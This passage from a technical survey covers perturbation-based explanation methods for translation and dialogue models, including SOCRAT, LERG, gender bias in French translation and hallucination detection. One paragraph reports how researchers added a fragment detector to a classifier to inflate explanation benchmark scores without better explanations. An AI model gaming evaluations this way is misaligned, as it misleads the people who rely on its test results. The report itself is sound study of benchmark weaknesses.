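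Redundant words cause a similar problem. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one of the three adjectives leaves the review positive, so none is necessary, but each may be sufficient. An analyst who only tests removing one word at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

#### Perturbation curves

To avoid having to choose how many words to alter, the analyst can alter the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on, and plot how much the output has changed at each step. The area under this perturbation curve summarises the ranking in one number.

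In the invented data, "charmante" appeared in 90% of outputs when the input contained both "nurse" and "charming", in 30% with only "charming", and never without "charming". If an explanation ranks "charming" first, removing words in ranked order lowers the rate by 90 percentage points after one removal, and the total drop is still 90 points after two. If it ranks "nurse" first, the total drops are 60 and 90 points. The average drop is 90 points for the first ranking and 75 for the second, so the curve correctly scores the first ranking higher. Keeping only the top-ranked word also supports ranking "charming" first, since the rate is 30% with "charming" alone and zero with "nurse" alone.

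Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the fall in an output score, so a larger area under the curve means a better explanation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead plots the probability that remains, so a smaller area is better.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare explanations that divide the text into units of different lengths. Removing a ten-word phrase will usually do more damage than removing one word, so they rank the units by score per token and plot the curve against the percentage of tokens removed. They calculate the area only up to 20%, which excludes the most badly damaged texts.

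The test has to measure the same quantity as the explanation. For example, an explanation based on free generation includes the effect of "nurse" on "charmante" through the French noun, but a test based on fixed-output scoring excludes this effect because it holds the noun fixed. The explanation then seems wrong even though it correctly describes what the translator would write.

A perturbation curve also does not reflect the size of the scores. Zhou and Shah prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as they define them, depend only on the order of the words. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 for two words therefore get the same result as 0.60 and 0.59.

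### When the test repeats the method

Many explanation methods alter the input and measure the effect, and the tests of those methods do the same. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can do better than leaving out one word at a time on two published tests. In one, the tester removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. In the other, the tester removes each word separately and checks whether the scores rank the words by the effect. Because the method calculates its scores from those same removals, it is guaranteed a perfect result on the second test, so that result isn't evidence that single deletions measure influence well.

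Zhou and Shah add that, for any method, one can construct a test it will win by measuring how close other explanations come to its own. They conclude from this that people who accept a measure as the standard of quality should search for the explanation that scores best on it. Their search builds a ranking word by word and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, ahead of LIME's 0.682. It also did well on average on measures it had not optimised, and they found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the classifier. Their argument is consistent but leaves open whether the chosen measure is the right one.

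The choice of output score can also favour one method over another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that an explanation usually gets the best perturbation curve when the test uses the same output score as the explanation did.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the test scores of explanations without improving the explanations. They put a detector in front of a sentiment classifier and trained it to recognise whether a text was a complete review, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. Complete reviews went to the classifier. The system reported full confidence in the original label for the highlighted words alone and no confidence in it for the remaining words. With highlights based on attention, comprehensiveness (the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed) rose from 0.18 to 0.89,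 although neither the highlights nor the predictions for complete reviews changed. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

Hsia and colleagues' trick works because fragments look so different from normal text that a model can detect them. A translator is unlikely to contain such a detector, but it may still react to text that looks odd, and a removal test can't distinguish that reaction from the influence of the missing words.

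#### How much text each method keeps

Some tests remove words at random, with probabilities based on the scores. Zhao and Shan used such tests to compare ReAGent with seven other methods. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If each score is the probability of keeping the word, the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 2.4, so the second may do better just because more of the input is left.

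Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives all methods the same average. Raising the second set to the power 3.3 gives about 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31, which average 0.5, like the first set. They repeat the comparison at many averages and plot the results. On two open language models, no method was consistently best at sufficiency, but Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness. Some of ReAGent's lead in the earlier comparison could therefore be due to how much text it kept, though checking this would require rerunning that comparison with the correction.

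#### Rewriting instead of removing

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, test explanations by replacing words with natural alternatives. They hide the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and a separate language model fills the gaps with words meant to flip the classifier's decision. If the decision doesn't change, they hide another 10%, up to half the text. They judge an explanation more faithful if fewer tokens have to be hidden to flip the decision.

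An altered text counted as unnatural if the model under study gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. With an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma-2b, 1% to 11% of the rewritten texts were unnatural by this measure, compared with 20% to 81% of texts with tokens erased, depending on which explanation method had chosen the tokens, and more than 93% of texts with mask tokens. With a version fine-tuned on the classification task, the share was under 3% for every type of replacement.

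Explanation methods ranked similarly no matter which of three language models did the rewriting. Erasing words, replacing them with placeholders and blocking attention to them gave rankings that agreed poorly with one another for the instruction-tuned classifier. So a paper's finding that one explanation method beats another may depend on how the researchers removed the words.

The test also showed that some methods do little better than random selection. On film reviews with the fine-tuned classifier and the smallest rewriting model, the best method had to hide 33% of the tokens on average, compared with 44% for Kernel SHAP and 45% for random selection. On news articles with the instruction-tuned classifier, no method consistently beat random selection.

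Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried this only on classification and left translation for future work. For the nurse sentence, a language model could rewrite the top-ranked English words until the French adjective changed from "charmante" to "charmant". The test would suit a question about gender well because it has a definite target. They mention a risk that the rewriting model may flip the result by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. The test could also favour explanations built from similar fill-ins, so it reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it.

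An analyst can test an explanation with a different kind of alteration from the one used to produce it. If the ranking of input words came from swapping words, the analyst can test it by deleting words or having a language model rewrite the input. A ranking that clearly beats random order under all of these is much less likely to depend on one kind of alteration.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues test explanations without altering the input. They feed the scores from a trained translation model into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained model and measure how well that model learns to translate, on the assumption that correct scores should help it more. But the scores carry information about the reference translation, and the scores that helped most were those that a network of this type could easily reproduce. The test may therefore be biased towards explanations that resemble attention.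 Applying it to SOCRAT would also require a lot of computation, since a training set of 100,000 sentences, at 100 variants per sentence, would take ten million queries.

### Predicting the output for new variants

An analyst can test the scores themselves, not just their order, by fitting the regression to 80 of 100 variants and checking its predictions on the other 20. *ContextCite* (2024) uses prediction error to judge scores for the parts of a text that a language model drew on. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), the method removes parts at random and fits a lasso to the change in the response's probability. ContextCite's evaluation, on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, tracks the average error as the number of altered contexts grows, which helps an analyst decide how many queries are enough.

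A regression's prediction error should be compared with the error from always predicting the average and with the lowest error achievable. In the invented data, "charmante" appears in 12 of 40 outputs, so always predicting 0.30 gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting the exact rate for each combination of "nurse" and "charming" would still give an error of 0.075, because variants with the same presence code don't always produce the same result. The best possible R² is therefore 1 − 0.075/0.21, or about 0.64. An R² of 0.60 may look mediocre, but here it is close to the best possible. The analyst can estimate this limit by making several variants with the same presence code and measuring how much their outputs differ.

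Accurate predictions show only that the scores work for the kind of variants tested. For example, if two words are always removed together, the held-out variants can't show whether the scores divide their joint effect correctly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this dependence into its definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful with respect to a model, a family of changes and a tolerance if they predict the observed effects of those changes within the tolerance. The definition also requires the model's training to have covered such changes. Single-word swaps roughly meet this requirement, but heavy deletion usually doesn't. For example, an analyst could claim that the scores predict the effect of any single-word swap on the rate of "charmante" to within 0.10, and someone else could check that claim with new queries.

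### Repeating the analysis

A correct explanation should also hold when the method is run again with new variants and new random seeds. This is a harder test than resampling the existing variants, because it includes the randomness in generating them. Sending the original variants to the model again shows how much of the difference between runs comes from the model's randomness.

Some disagreement between runs is normal. Suppose "nurse" is missing from 10 of 100 variants, and "charmante" appears in 90% of the outputs with "nurse" and 30% of those without it. The estimated effect of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.15. Estimates from two runs will differ by more than 0.2 about a third of the time, and by more than 0.4 about one time in 20. If a word's rank changes between runs, the cause may be too few variants without that word.

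Agreement between runs rules out chance as the cause of a result, but it does not rule out faults in the altered inputs. If some words are always deleted together, or if deletions shorten the translation, every run will be biased in the same way.

### Words that should have no influence

A table for a 20-word sentence and a 25-word translation has 500 scores. If no input word had any effect, about 25 scores would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. To find a suitable threshold without further queries, the analyst can shuffle the outputs among the variants, so that each presence code goes with the output of some other variant, and fit the scores again. Any high score is now due to chance. The analyst can repeat this 200 times, record the largest score from each shuffle, and accept a link in the original table only if its score exceeds 95% of those recorded.

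Another check, which requires no extra model queries, is to add an imaginary word to the presence codes, with its ones and zeros drawn at random. It corresponds to nothing in the input, so its true score is zero. SOCRAT's positive prior may still give it a positive score, in which case real words with similar scores can be ignored.

The analyst can also add real words, for example by putting an unrelated sentence after the one under study. Vafa and colleagues did something similar when they joined pairs of German sentences. The model may legitimately use the added sentence as context, so the analyst should first swap it for several others and check whether the translation of the original sentence changes. If it doesn't, a strong link from an added word to that translation is probably a false attribution.

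## Applying the method to translation systems

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran SOCRAT on three English-to-German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, which they queried over the internet; a ready-made neural model from OpenNMT, an open-source translation library; and a native German speaker fluent in English. They used 100 variants of each sentence and the same settings for all three.

### One sentence, three translators

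The three translators gave different translations of "Students said they looked forward to his class", but SOCRAT grouped the words in mostly the same way, around the sentence's two phrases. The group containing the subject always ranked first.

This agreement may partly come from the variants. In the published variants, "looked" never disappears without "forward", so the regression tends to give the two words similar scores regardless of the translator.

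The dependency scores were generally higher for the human than for the machines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take this as a sign that the human's translations were more coherent. They suggest that the human may have benefited from context, since the machines carried nothing over from one variant to the next. That context also makes the scores hard to compare, because the human translated the variants "in one go", according to their supplement, and so the human's answers were not independent.

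Suppose "class" can be translated as either "Unterricht" or "Kurs" in a given sentence. A machine that translates each variant independently might write "Unterricht" in 60% of the variants that contain "class". A person who chose "Unterricht" for the first variant will probably keep using it, which pushes the rate towards 100%. This raises the score, even though the person relies on "class" no more than the machine does. The uncertainty intervals also become too narrow, because the regression treats the person's single decision as many independent observations.

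The instructions may have raised the human's scores further. The human was told to translate a variant word for word, as far as possible, if it made no sense. This ties each German word to one English word in the most broken variants, and the machines had no such instruction. A fairer test would give each variant to a different person, or mix the variants with unrelated sentences and spread the work over several days. For a chat model, the equivalent is to start a new conversation for each variant.

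### Comparison with attention

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could look inside the OpenNMT model, so they compared SOCRAT's explanation with the model's attention weights. Attention is the mechanism by which such a model draws on the source sentence. Before it writes an output word, it computes a weighted average

c = Σ αᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is a list of numbers for source position i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Each output word has its own weights, so a translation yields a table with the same rows and columns as the dependency scores.

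Attention weights can't be compared directly with SOCRAT's scores, because they add up to 1 over the source words but not over the output words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola so clustered the attention table and compared the resulting groups with SOCRAT's for an example sentence. The overall structure agreed, though SOCRAT's links were more conservative for function words such as "to" and "for". SOCRAT also traced a placeholder for an unknown word in the output to "appeals" in the source.

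One matching example would be weak support even if attention reliably showed which inputs a model uses, and researchers dispute that it does. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, argues that if different attention weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it. In their experiments, randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to consider the whole model. They found alternative weights that preserved the predictions, but these did badly on a separate diagnostic test, which suggests that the trained weights had captured something useful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate has not settled the question.

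That exchange was mostly about classifiers. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested a German-to-English OpenNMT model with two layers of 500 units, the same size as the one in the SOCRAT study. They altered the attention weights for one output word at a time, kept the rest of the translation fixed, and checked whether the model still chose the same word.

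| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different position on top | 33% | 6% |
| Equal for all positions | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| Only the position with the largest weight kept | 71% | 83% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's choices. Their figures support this much better for function words, such as articles and pronouns, than for content words. About four in five content words changed under all three substitutions they tried, and most stayed the same when the model could use only the position with the most attention. The other 21% of content words, which survived at least one substitution, are a lower limit because other substitutions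 might have preserved more. Function words matter most for questions about gender in French, since they include "ce" and "cette".

SOCRAT also measures something different from attention, because it alters the source words themselves. An attention weight applies to the encoder's vector for a source position. That vector represents the word in its context, so the one for "nurse" can contain information about "charming". A large weight on that position therefore doesn't show which of the two words mattered.

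### Source-word importance

The resemblance between SOCRAT and attention later led to a misleading comparison. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) wanted to compare their method with SOCRAT but found it complicated to implement. They used attention scores instead, reasoning that the two are closely similar. Their method beat attention, but they never ran SOCRAT, so the result doesn't show whether their method is better than SOCRAT.

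He and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that needs full access to the model. It starts from a blank input, in which every word's vector is zero, and moves to the real sentence in 300 steps. At each step it calculates how much a tiny change in each source word's vector would alter the probability of each output word. Adding up these effects over all the steps gives a table with one number for each pair of source and output words. The importance of a source word is based on the sum of its row.

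The ranking was tested by blanking out or replacing the top-ranked words and measuring how far the translation's BLEU score fell. When five words were altered in each Chinese sentence, altering the top-ranked words lowered the score by over 4 points more than altering randomly chosen words, and by about 1 point more than altering words chosen by attention.

They also compared integrated gradients with removing one word at a time and ranking the words by the fall in BLEU, which requires a reference translation. Single removals gave the better ranking when the test altered one word, but integrated gradients did better when it altered two or more. One would expect this if some words interact or are redundant.

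Relative to how often they occurred, nouns were the most important type of word in Chinese-to-English translation, prepositions in English-to-French, and punctuation in English-to-Japanese. In all three, source words that correspond to several output words were more important. This last result may partly come from the calculation, which adds up the numbers in each source word's row, since a word that contributes to several output words has more large numbers in its row.

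He and colleagues then used low importance to find source words that the model had failed to translate. Annotators marked 553 such words in 500 Chinese sentences. Flagging the 15% of words with the lowest importance gave an F1 score of 0.342. F1 combines the share of missing words found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Ranking words by single removals gave 0.192, and ranking them by attention gave 0.119. Even the best of these methods is too inaccurate to rely on without a human check, but an analyst can apply the same idea to SOCRAT's table by looking for content words whose entire row is near zero.

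### Gendered words in Azure's French translations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already shown, with the planted "However", that SOCRAT could trace a bias they had put into a model. They then used Azure to translate English sentences about people of unspecified gender into French. SOCRAT found strong links from "doctor" to the masculine "ce", and from "nurse" and "charming" to feminine words. The links were weaker in a similar plural sentence, where the French did not require a gender. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not state how many variants they used, and the results describe Azure as it was in 2017.

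The link from "charming" to "danseuse" is more suspicious than the link from "doctor" to "ce", because no grammatical rule connects the first pair. The second link is partly ordinary grammar, since the determiner has to agree with the noun that translates "doctor".

The word "ce" is also an imperfect sign of masculine gender. French uses "ce" in "ce médecin" but "cet" before a masculine noun that starts with a vowel, as in "cet ingénieur". If a variant replaces "doctor" with "engineer", "ce" can disappear even though the translation stays masculine. SOCRAT would correctly record that "ce" depends on "doctor", but that dependence would not be evidence about gender. For studying gender, it is better to record whether each output is masculine or feminine than to look for one particular word.

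It also helps to compare the two genders directly. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why an English-to-French model wrote "il" rather than "elle", instead of only why it wrote "il". In one example, the ordinary explanation highlights the English word "vase". The contrastive explanation also highlights "nouveau vase", the masculine French words the model had already written. With access only to the model's text, one can compare how many outputs contain "danseuse" and how many contain "danseur", setting aside those that contain neither.

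The biggest gap in such an explanation is that it doesn't show the translator's default. If a translator uses masculine forms in 97% of variants, whatever the words, no source word can have much influence on gender. The dependency scores then look harmless even though the translator is strongly biased, so the overall rate of masculine forms has to appear next to the scores.

### Gender choice in newer models

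*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measures this default, which it calls Prior Bias. It studies decoder-only models, the design behind most large language models, in which a single network reads the source and writes the translation. On measures of gender, these models generally did no better than older translation models, which use separate networks for reading and writing. Further training, for example to follow instructions, reduced the masculine default and improved the models' use of context.

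*Inseq* (2023), which introduces a toolkit for explaining text-generating models, tested a Turkish-to-English translation model on 49 sentences about occupations. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". The model strongly favored "he", writing "she" in only 5 sentences and never using a gender-neutral form.

In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested how well four open language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, translate into French. They wrote 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, with masculine, feminine and inclusive versions of every sentence, giving 2,418 sentence pairs. The models translated inclusive language consistently worse than masculine or feminine language. They almost never produced "iel", a gender-neutral French pronoun, even when the prompt was designed to encourage such forms. These are small or medium-sized models from 2024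 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the largest systems of 2026.

The dataset also supplies ready-made variants. In many sentences only one English word indicates the gender, such as the pronoun in a sentence about a dietitian known for meeting the needs of "his", "her" or "their" patients. French uses "ses patients" in all three cases, so the dietitian's gender can only show in the word for "dietitian" and the words that agree with it. If "his" becomes "her" and the translator still writes "diététicien", the pronoun did not affect the noun's gender. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) tests such pairs and finds that translation models use these cues inconsistently and often default to the masculine.

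These tests count the genders models choose but don't show which other words influenced the choice. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) used contrastive explanations to identify the source words behind a model's choice of gender, and found a noticeable overlap with the words people perceive as gendered. This overlap makes the explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful, since people and models may follow the same stereotypes.

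### Output words that depend on too many source words

A translation system's output can also depend on irrelevant words rather than on a clear cue. *Perturbation-based QE* (Dinh and Niehues, 2023) gives the example of an English-to-German system that translated "housekeeper" with the feminine "Haushälterin", although "he" showed that the housekeeper was a man. Replacing "he" did not change the noun, but replacing "chief", "gave", "tip", "was" or "helpful" sometimes produced the masculine form.

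Their method turns this pattern into a warning sign and needs only text access. In the English-to-German setting, it works as follows:

1. For each content word in the source, the language model RoBERTa suggests 30 replacements, and the system translates all the resulting sentences.
2. A program aligns each new translation with the original one, word by word.
3. If an output word stays the same for more than 95% of the replacements, the source word doesn't influence it. If more than 90% of its versions are different from one another, the method treats it as the direct translation of the source word. Anything in between counts as influence.
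4. An output word under the influence of more than two source words, not counting the one it directly translates, gets the label "bad".

Dinh and Niehues' method caught 39% of the wrongly gendered words from a conventional translation system and 66% of those from Flan-UL2, a language model prompted to translate. A model trained on human quality ratings caught 2% and 7%. Fewer than one in 20 of the words that Dinh and Niehues' method flagged were gender errors, but the others may have been wrong in different ways, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms. The trained model did better on a general test of English-to-German translation quality, where its correlation with human labels was 0.370, compared with 0.287 for Dinh and Niehues' method.

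The 95% threshold gives false positives for systems whose output varies by chance. With 30 replacements, an output word counts as influenced if it changes at least twice. If random sampling alone changes the word 5% of the time, it will reach that count for about 45% of the source words that have no influence on it. Running the unchanged sentence several times first would reveal this random variation.

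### Translations that ignore the source

A worse failure is hallucination, a fluent translation that has little to do with the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured how much of a translation came from the source sentence rather than from the words the model had already written. Using a low source share as a warning sign doubled the accuracy of detecting the most severe cases. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown word at the start of the output, and found that the model then largely ignored the source.

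Both methods need the network's internal values. With text-only access, the nearest equivalent is to replace the content words of the source and look for output words that never change. Suppose a system translates "The nurse is charming" as "L'infirmière est charmante depuis mardi", which adds "since Tuesday". If "mardi" still appears after every replacement of "nurse" and "charming", nothing in the source supports it. "Est" will also remain after most replacements, but it translates "is", and an unchanged word is suspicious only if it has no counterpart in the source.

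Other hallucinations are too sensitive to changes in the input. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes hallucinations that occur on ordinary input from those that appear when a small change, such as a misspelling, ruins a previously good translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* counts the second kind when a translation's BLEU score falls from at least 20 to at most 3 after the change. If "mardi" appears only for the exact original sentence, changing any source word will remove it, so it will seem to depend on the whole sentence even though none of the words means "Tuesday". Dinh and Niehues' rule could catch such a word, but a search for output words that stay the same whatever the input would miss it.

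The pattern across the whole table of dependency scores may also help identify hallucinations. In a normal translation, the source words that matter change as the output proceeds. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that during hallucinations the contributions of the source words stayed roughly the same from one output word to the next, and were disproportionately high at the start of the source. Neighbouring columns in the table would then look alike. That study also used the model's internal values, so the pattern may be harder to see in scores estimated from 100 text outputs.

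### Auditing one suspicious translation

Suppose a service translates "The dancer is charming" as "La danseuse est charmante", and someone suspects that "charming" caused it to choose the feminine "danseuse". Because this is one question about one sentence, the test doesn't require an autoencoder or grouping the words. About 120 queries are enough for a first answer.

1. Decide what to count. Here it is whether the dancer is feminine or masculine, and outputs that show neither form a separate category.
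2. Send the unchanged sentence 20 times, each time as a separate request, and add a few harmless edits such as "The dancer's charming". If the gender varies, the later steps need repeated queries too.
3. List 30 other adjectives in advance and put each one in place of "charming". Suppose the original always comes back feminine but only 12 of the 30 new sentences do. The adjective then clearly matters, although the rate of 40% is uncertain. For adjectives of this kind in general, it could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.
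4. Replace "dancer" with 30 other nouns for people and keep "charming". If many of them also become feminine, compare them with the same nouns and a neutral adjective, since some, like "nurse", may be feminine anyway.
5. Replace both words at once with 30 other pairs. The share of feminine results shows the translator's default for short sentences of this type.
6. Add a clear cue, as in "The dancer is charming, and he knows it". If the translator still writes "danseuse", it has made an error that no reading of the English can justify. If it switches to "danseur", "charming" influences the gender only when the sentence leaves it open.

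Reading the outputs, as well as counting them, can help explain the translator's choice of gender. If "graceful" and "pretty" produce feminine translations while "famous" and "strong" produce masculine ones, the translator is probably following a stereotype about adjectives. If the 12 feminine results show no such pattern, the choice may depend on incidental details of wording, and the original sentence might have been translated with either gender.

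## Applying the method to dialogue systems

"How are you today?" has only a few good French translations but countless possible answers. The words of an answer also rarely correspond to words in the question. In an example from Tuan and colleagues, the reply is "Good. Thank you for asking." No word in this reply translates a word in the question, although "Good" answers "How are you".

Testing a dialogue model by free generation takes more queries because its replies vary so much. In the translation example, "charmante" appeared in 90% of outputs when the input contained both "nurse" and "charming". If removing a word halves that rate, about 16 variants with the word and 16 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. If a dialogue model writes "Good" in only 30% of its replies, detecting a halving takes about 120 variants with the word and 120 without it.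 A reply of "Fine, thanks" would also count as lacking "Good", despite its similar meaning.

### When every prompt gets the same reply

Older dialogue models often gave the same few replies to almost everything. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that this happens because a message can have many acceptable replies, and tested the idea on a translation model. They trained an English-to-German model on 5.8 million sentence pairs, then trained it again with some of the pairs shuffled, so that those English sentences were paired with unrelated German ones.

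| Training data | Output length, as a share of human text |
|---|---|
| Translation, no pairs shuffled | 98.9% |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0% |
| Film dialogue | 81.3% |

The output vocabulary also became less varied as more pairs were shuffled. When every pair is shuffled, the input gives no information about the output, so training does not reward the model for treating inputs differently. The dialogue model's replies were shorter than the output of the translator with 75% of its pairs shuffled, so either film dialogue is very loosely matched or something else also shortens the replies. The dialogue dataset may contribute because it is much smaller, with 221,000 examples. Wei and colleagues claim only that the mismatch could be one cause.

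Film subtitles contain many stock replies. In the subtitle data behind *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), 0.45% of sentences included "I don't know", and a model trained on 20 million exchanges ranked versions of that phrase highest. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) found that baseline models scored "I don't know" higher than the reply in their own training data for most prompts, but that tuning the training settings reduced this to under 5% of prompts.

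### SOCRAT on a weak dialogue model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built a dialogue model without such tuning, to see what SOCRAT would reveal about a flawed system. They trained the model, which had two layers and attention, on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles. Most of its replies were short and repetitive, but some looked sensible. For example, it answered "Can I get you two a cocktail?" with "No, thanks" and "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know".

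They explained the second of these replies using 50 variants. Only "What" and "you" had much influence on it. They concluded that the model used only part of the input and had probably memorised a connection between question words and replies. They thought the attention weights confirmed this.

This conclusion rests on one displayed example, and a constant reply could have produced the same result. Suppose 48 of the 50 variants got "I don't know". For a word missing from ten variants, the largest possible effect is then 20 percentage points, reached when both exceptions are among those ten. If all 50 variants got the same reply, the data contain no evidence about any word's effect.

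SOCRAT's regression gives words positive scores even when every variant of the input gets the same reply, though one would expect scores near zero. Because the regression has no intercept, it can only predict a reply that always appears by giving words positive scores. The words kept in the most variants get the highest scores. Suppose 40 variants keep only "What" and "you", ten keep all seven words, and every variant gets "I don't know". With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the regression gives "What" and "you" about 1.65 each and the other five words about 0.22. These scores look much like the published result, although no word had any effect. Adding an intercept with no prior and centring the words' prior on zero would bring all seven scores to zero.

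The published graph doesn't show whether this happened. The model gave different replies to different prompts, but it may have given the same reply to every variant of this one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the variants with the autoencoder they had trained on the WMT14 translation collection. Its variants of a line of film dialogue may be unlike the subtitles that were the dialogue model's only training data, which would make a stock reply likely. The attention weights don't settle the question either, because they only describe how the model processed the original prompt.

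The simplest check is to count, before fitting anything, how many variants got the original reply. A second is to send new prompts. If the model has learned to answer questions containing "What" and "you" with "I don't know", it should give that reply to "What did you buy her?" but not to "He bought her flowers." If it gives that reply to both, the two words don't explain the reply.

Even a clear link would not prove memorisation. If 0.45% of the replies in the 14 million exchanges contained "I don't know", that would be about 63,000 replies, and many may well follow questions containing "What" and "you". The model could then have learned a real pattern in film dialogue rather than particular exchanges. Counting how often such questions get this reply in the training data would show how strong the pattern is.

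### LERG

A reply can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. If removing a word cuts the probability of "I don't know" from 0.60 to 0.30 and every alternative is below 0.30, a model that always picks the most probable reply still gives the same text. Fixed-output scoring detects the drop in probability. Tuan and colleagues use it in LERG (local explanation of response generation), their method for dialogue.

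LERG takes a prompt x and its human reply y from the dataset, and measures how the model's probability for each word of y changes as the prompt changes.

The method has two versions. LERG_L resembles LIME. For each reply word yⱼ it divides the probability under an altered prompt x̃ by the original probability, and looks for the scores Φⱼ that minimise the average of

[P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − Φⱼᵀz]²

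where z is the presence code of x̃. Using the ratio makes the columns of the table comparable.

LERG_S resembles Shapley values. For each prompt word xᵢ it draws m altered prompts without that word, puts the word back into each, and averages the change in log-probability:

Φᵢⱼ = (1/m) × Σ [log P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)]

Suppose adding "How" to one altered prompt raises the probability of "Good" from 0.04 to 0.20, and adding it to another raises it from 0.05 to 0.15. The log probability rises by ln 5 = 1.61 in the first case and ln 3 = 1.10 in the second, so the score, which is the average, is about 1.35.

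Tuan and colleagues derive both versions from the average logarithm of the ratio. They drop the logarithm in LERG_L, arguing that it doesn't affect the order of the scores. Taking logarithms preserves the order of single ratios but can change the order of averages, so the two versions can rank the same words differently. For example, if removing word a gives ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 in two variants, and removing word b gives 0.9 and 0.2, the average ratio is lower for a (0.50 against 0.55), but the average logarithm is lower for b (−0.86 against −0.69).

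LERG_S and LERG_L also differ when the prompt has no effect on a reply word. LERG_S gives every prompt word a score of zero, because every change in log-probability is zero. LERG_L's formula has no intercept and the ratio is always 1, so the scores of the words kept in each variant have to add up to roughly 1. With a ten-word prompt and variants that keep five to ten words equally often, each word gets about 0.13. This barely changes the ranking because it affects every prompt word alike, but a reader could mistake it for weak influence.

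#### Three properties

Tuan and colleagues propose three properties that an explanation of a reply should have:

1. **Unbiased approximation.** All the scores in the table add up to approximately log P(y | x) − log P(y), the amount by which the prompt raises the log-probability of the reply.
2. **Consistency.** If adding a prompt word always changes one reply word more than another, whatever else the prompt contains, its score for the first reply word is higher.
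3. **Cause identification.** If adding one prompt word always does more for a reply word than adding another prompt word would, the first prompt word has the higher score.

"Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation" argues that LERG has all three properties, Shapley values have the second and third, and LIME has just the third, and then only if its fit reaches the optimum.

The first property is the most useful for spotting stock replies. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 with the prompt and 0.08 without it, the entries in the table add up to only 0.22. A specific reply might have a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.000001 without it, which gives a total of 6.9 even though the reply is much less probable.

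In practice, though, the total may be inaccurate. The proof requires altered prompts that range from empty to nearly complete. In the experiments, Tuan and colleagues changed at most half of each prompt, to avoid text too unlike normal dialogue. This limit is sensible for a language model, but it leaves the scores with little information about P(y), the probability without any prompt. An analyst who wants the total can measure it directly with two queries.

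#### Tests on everyday conversations

The main experiments used DailyDialog, a collection of conversations on everyday topics, and two language models fine-tuned on it, GPT and DialoGPT. Each method that needed altered prompts got 1,000 of them. They compared LERG_S with a Shapley method without the usual weights, and LERG_L with LIME.

In the necessity test, which removes the top-ranked prompt words, LERG_S did 12.8% better than the Shapley method and LERG_L did 2.2% better than LIME. In the sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-ranked words, the gains were 5.1% and 3.4%. LERG_S also beat the Shapley method on a dataset of conversations between people with assigned personas and on a dataset of news summaries.

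The necessity and sufficiency tests favour LERG_S to some extent, because they measure perplexity, which is calculated from log-probabilities. LERG_S estimates changes in log-probability, while LERG_L estimates changes in plain probability. The Shapley method also beat LERG_L on necessity, so how a method estimates the effects matters more than whether it divides by the original probability. Tuan and colleagues suspect that LERG_L and LIME had not reached their optimum.

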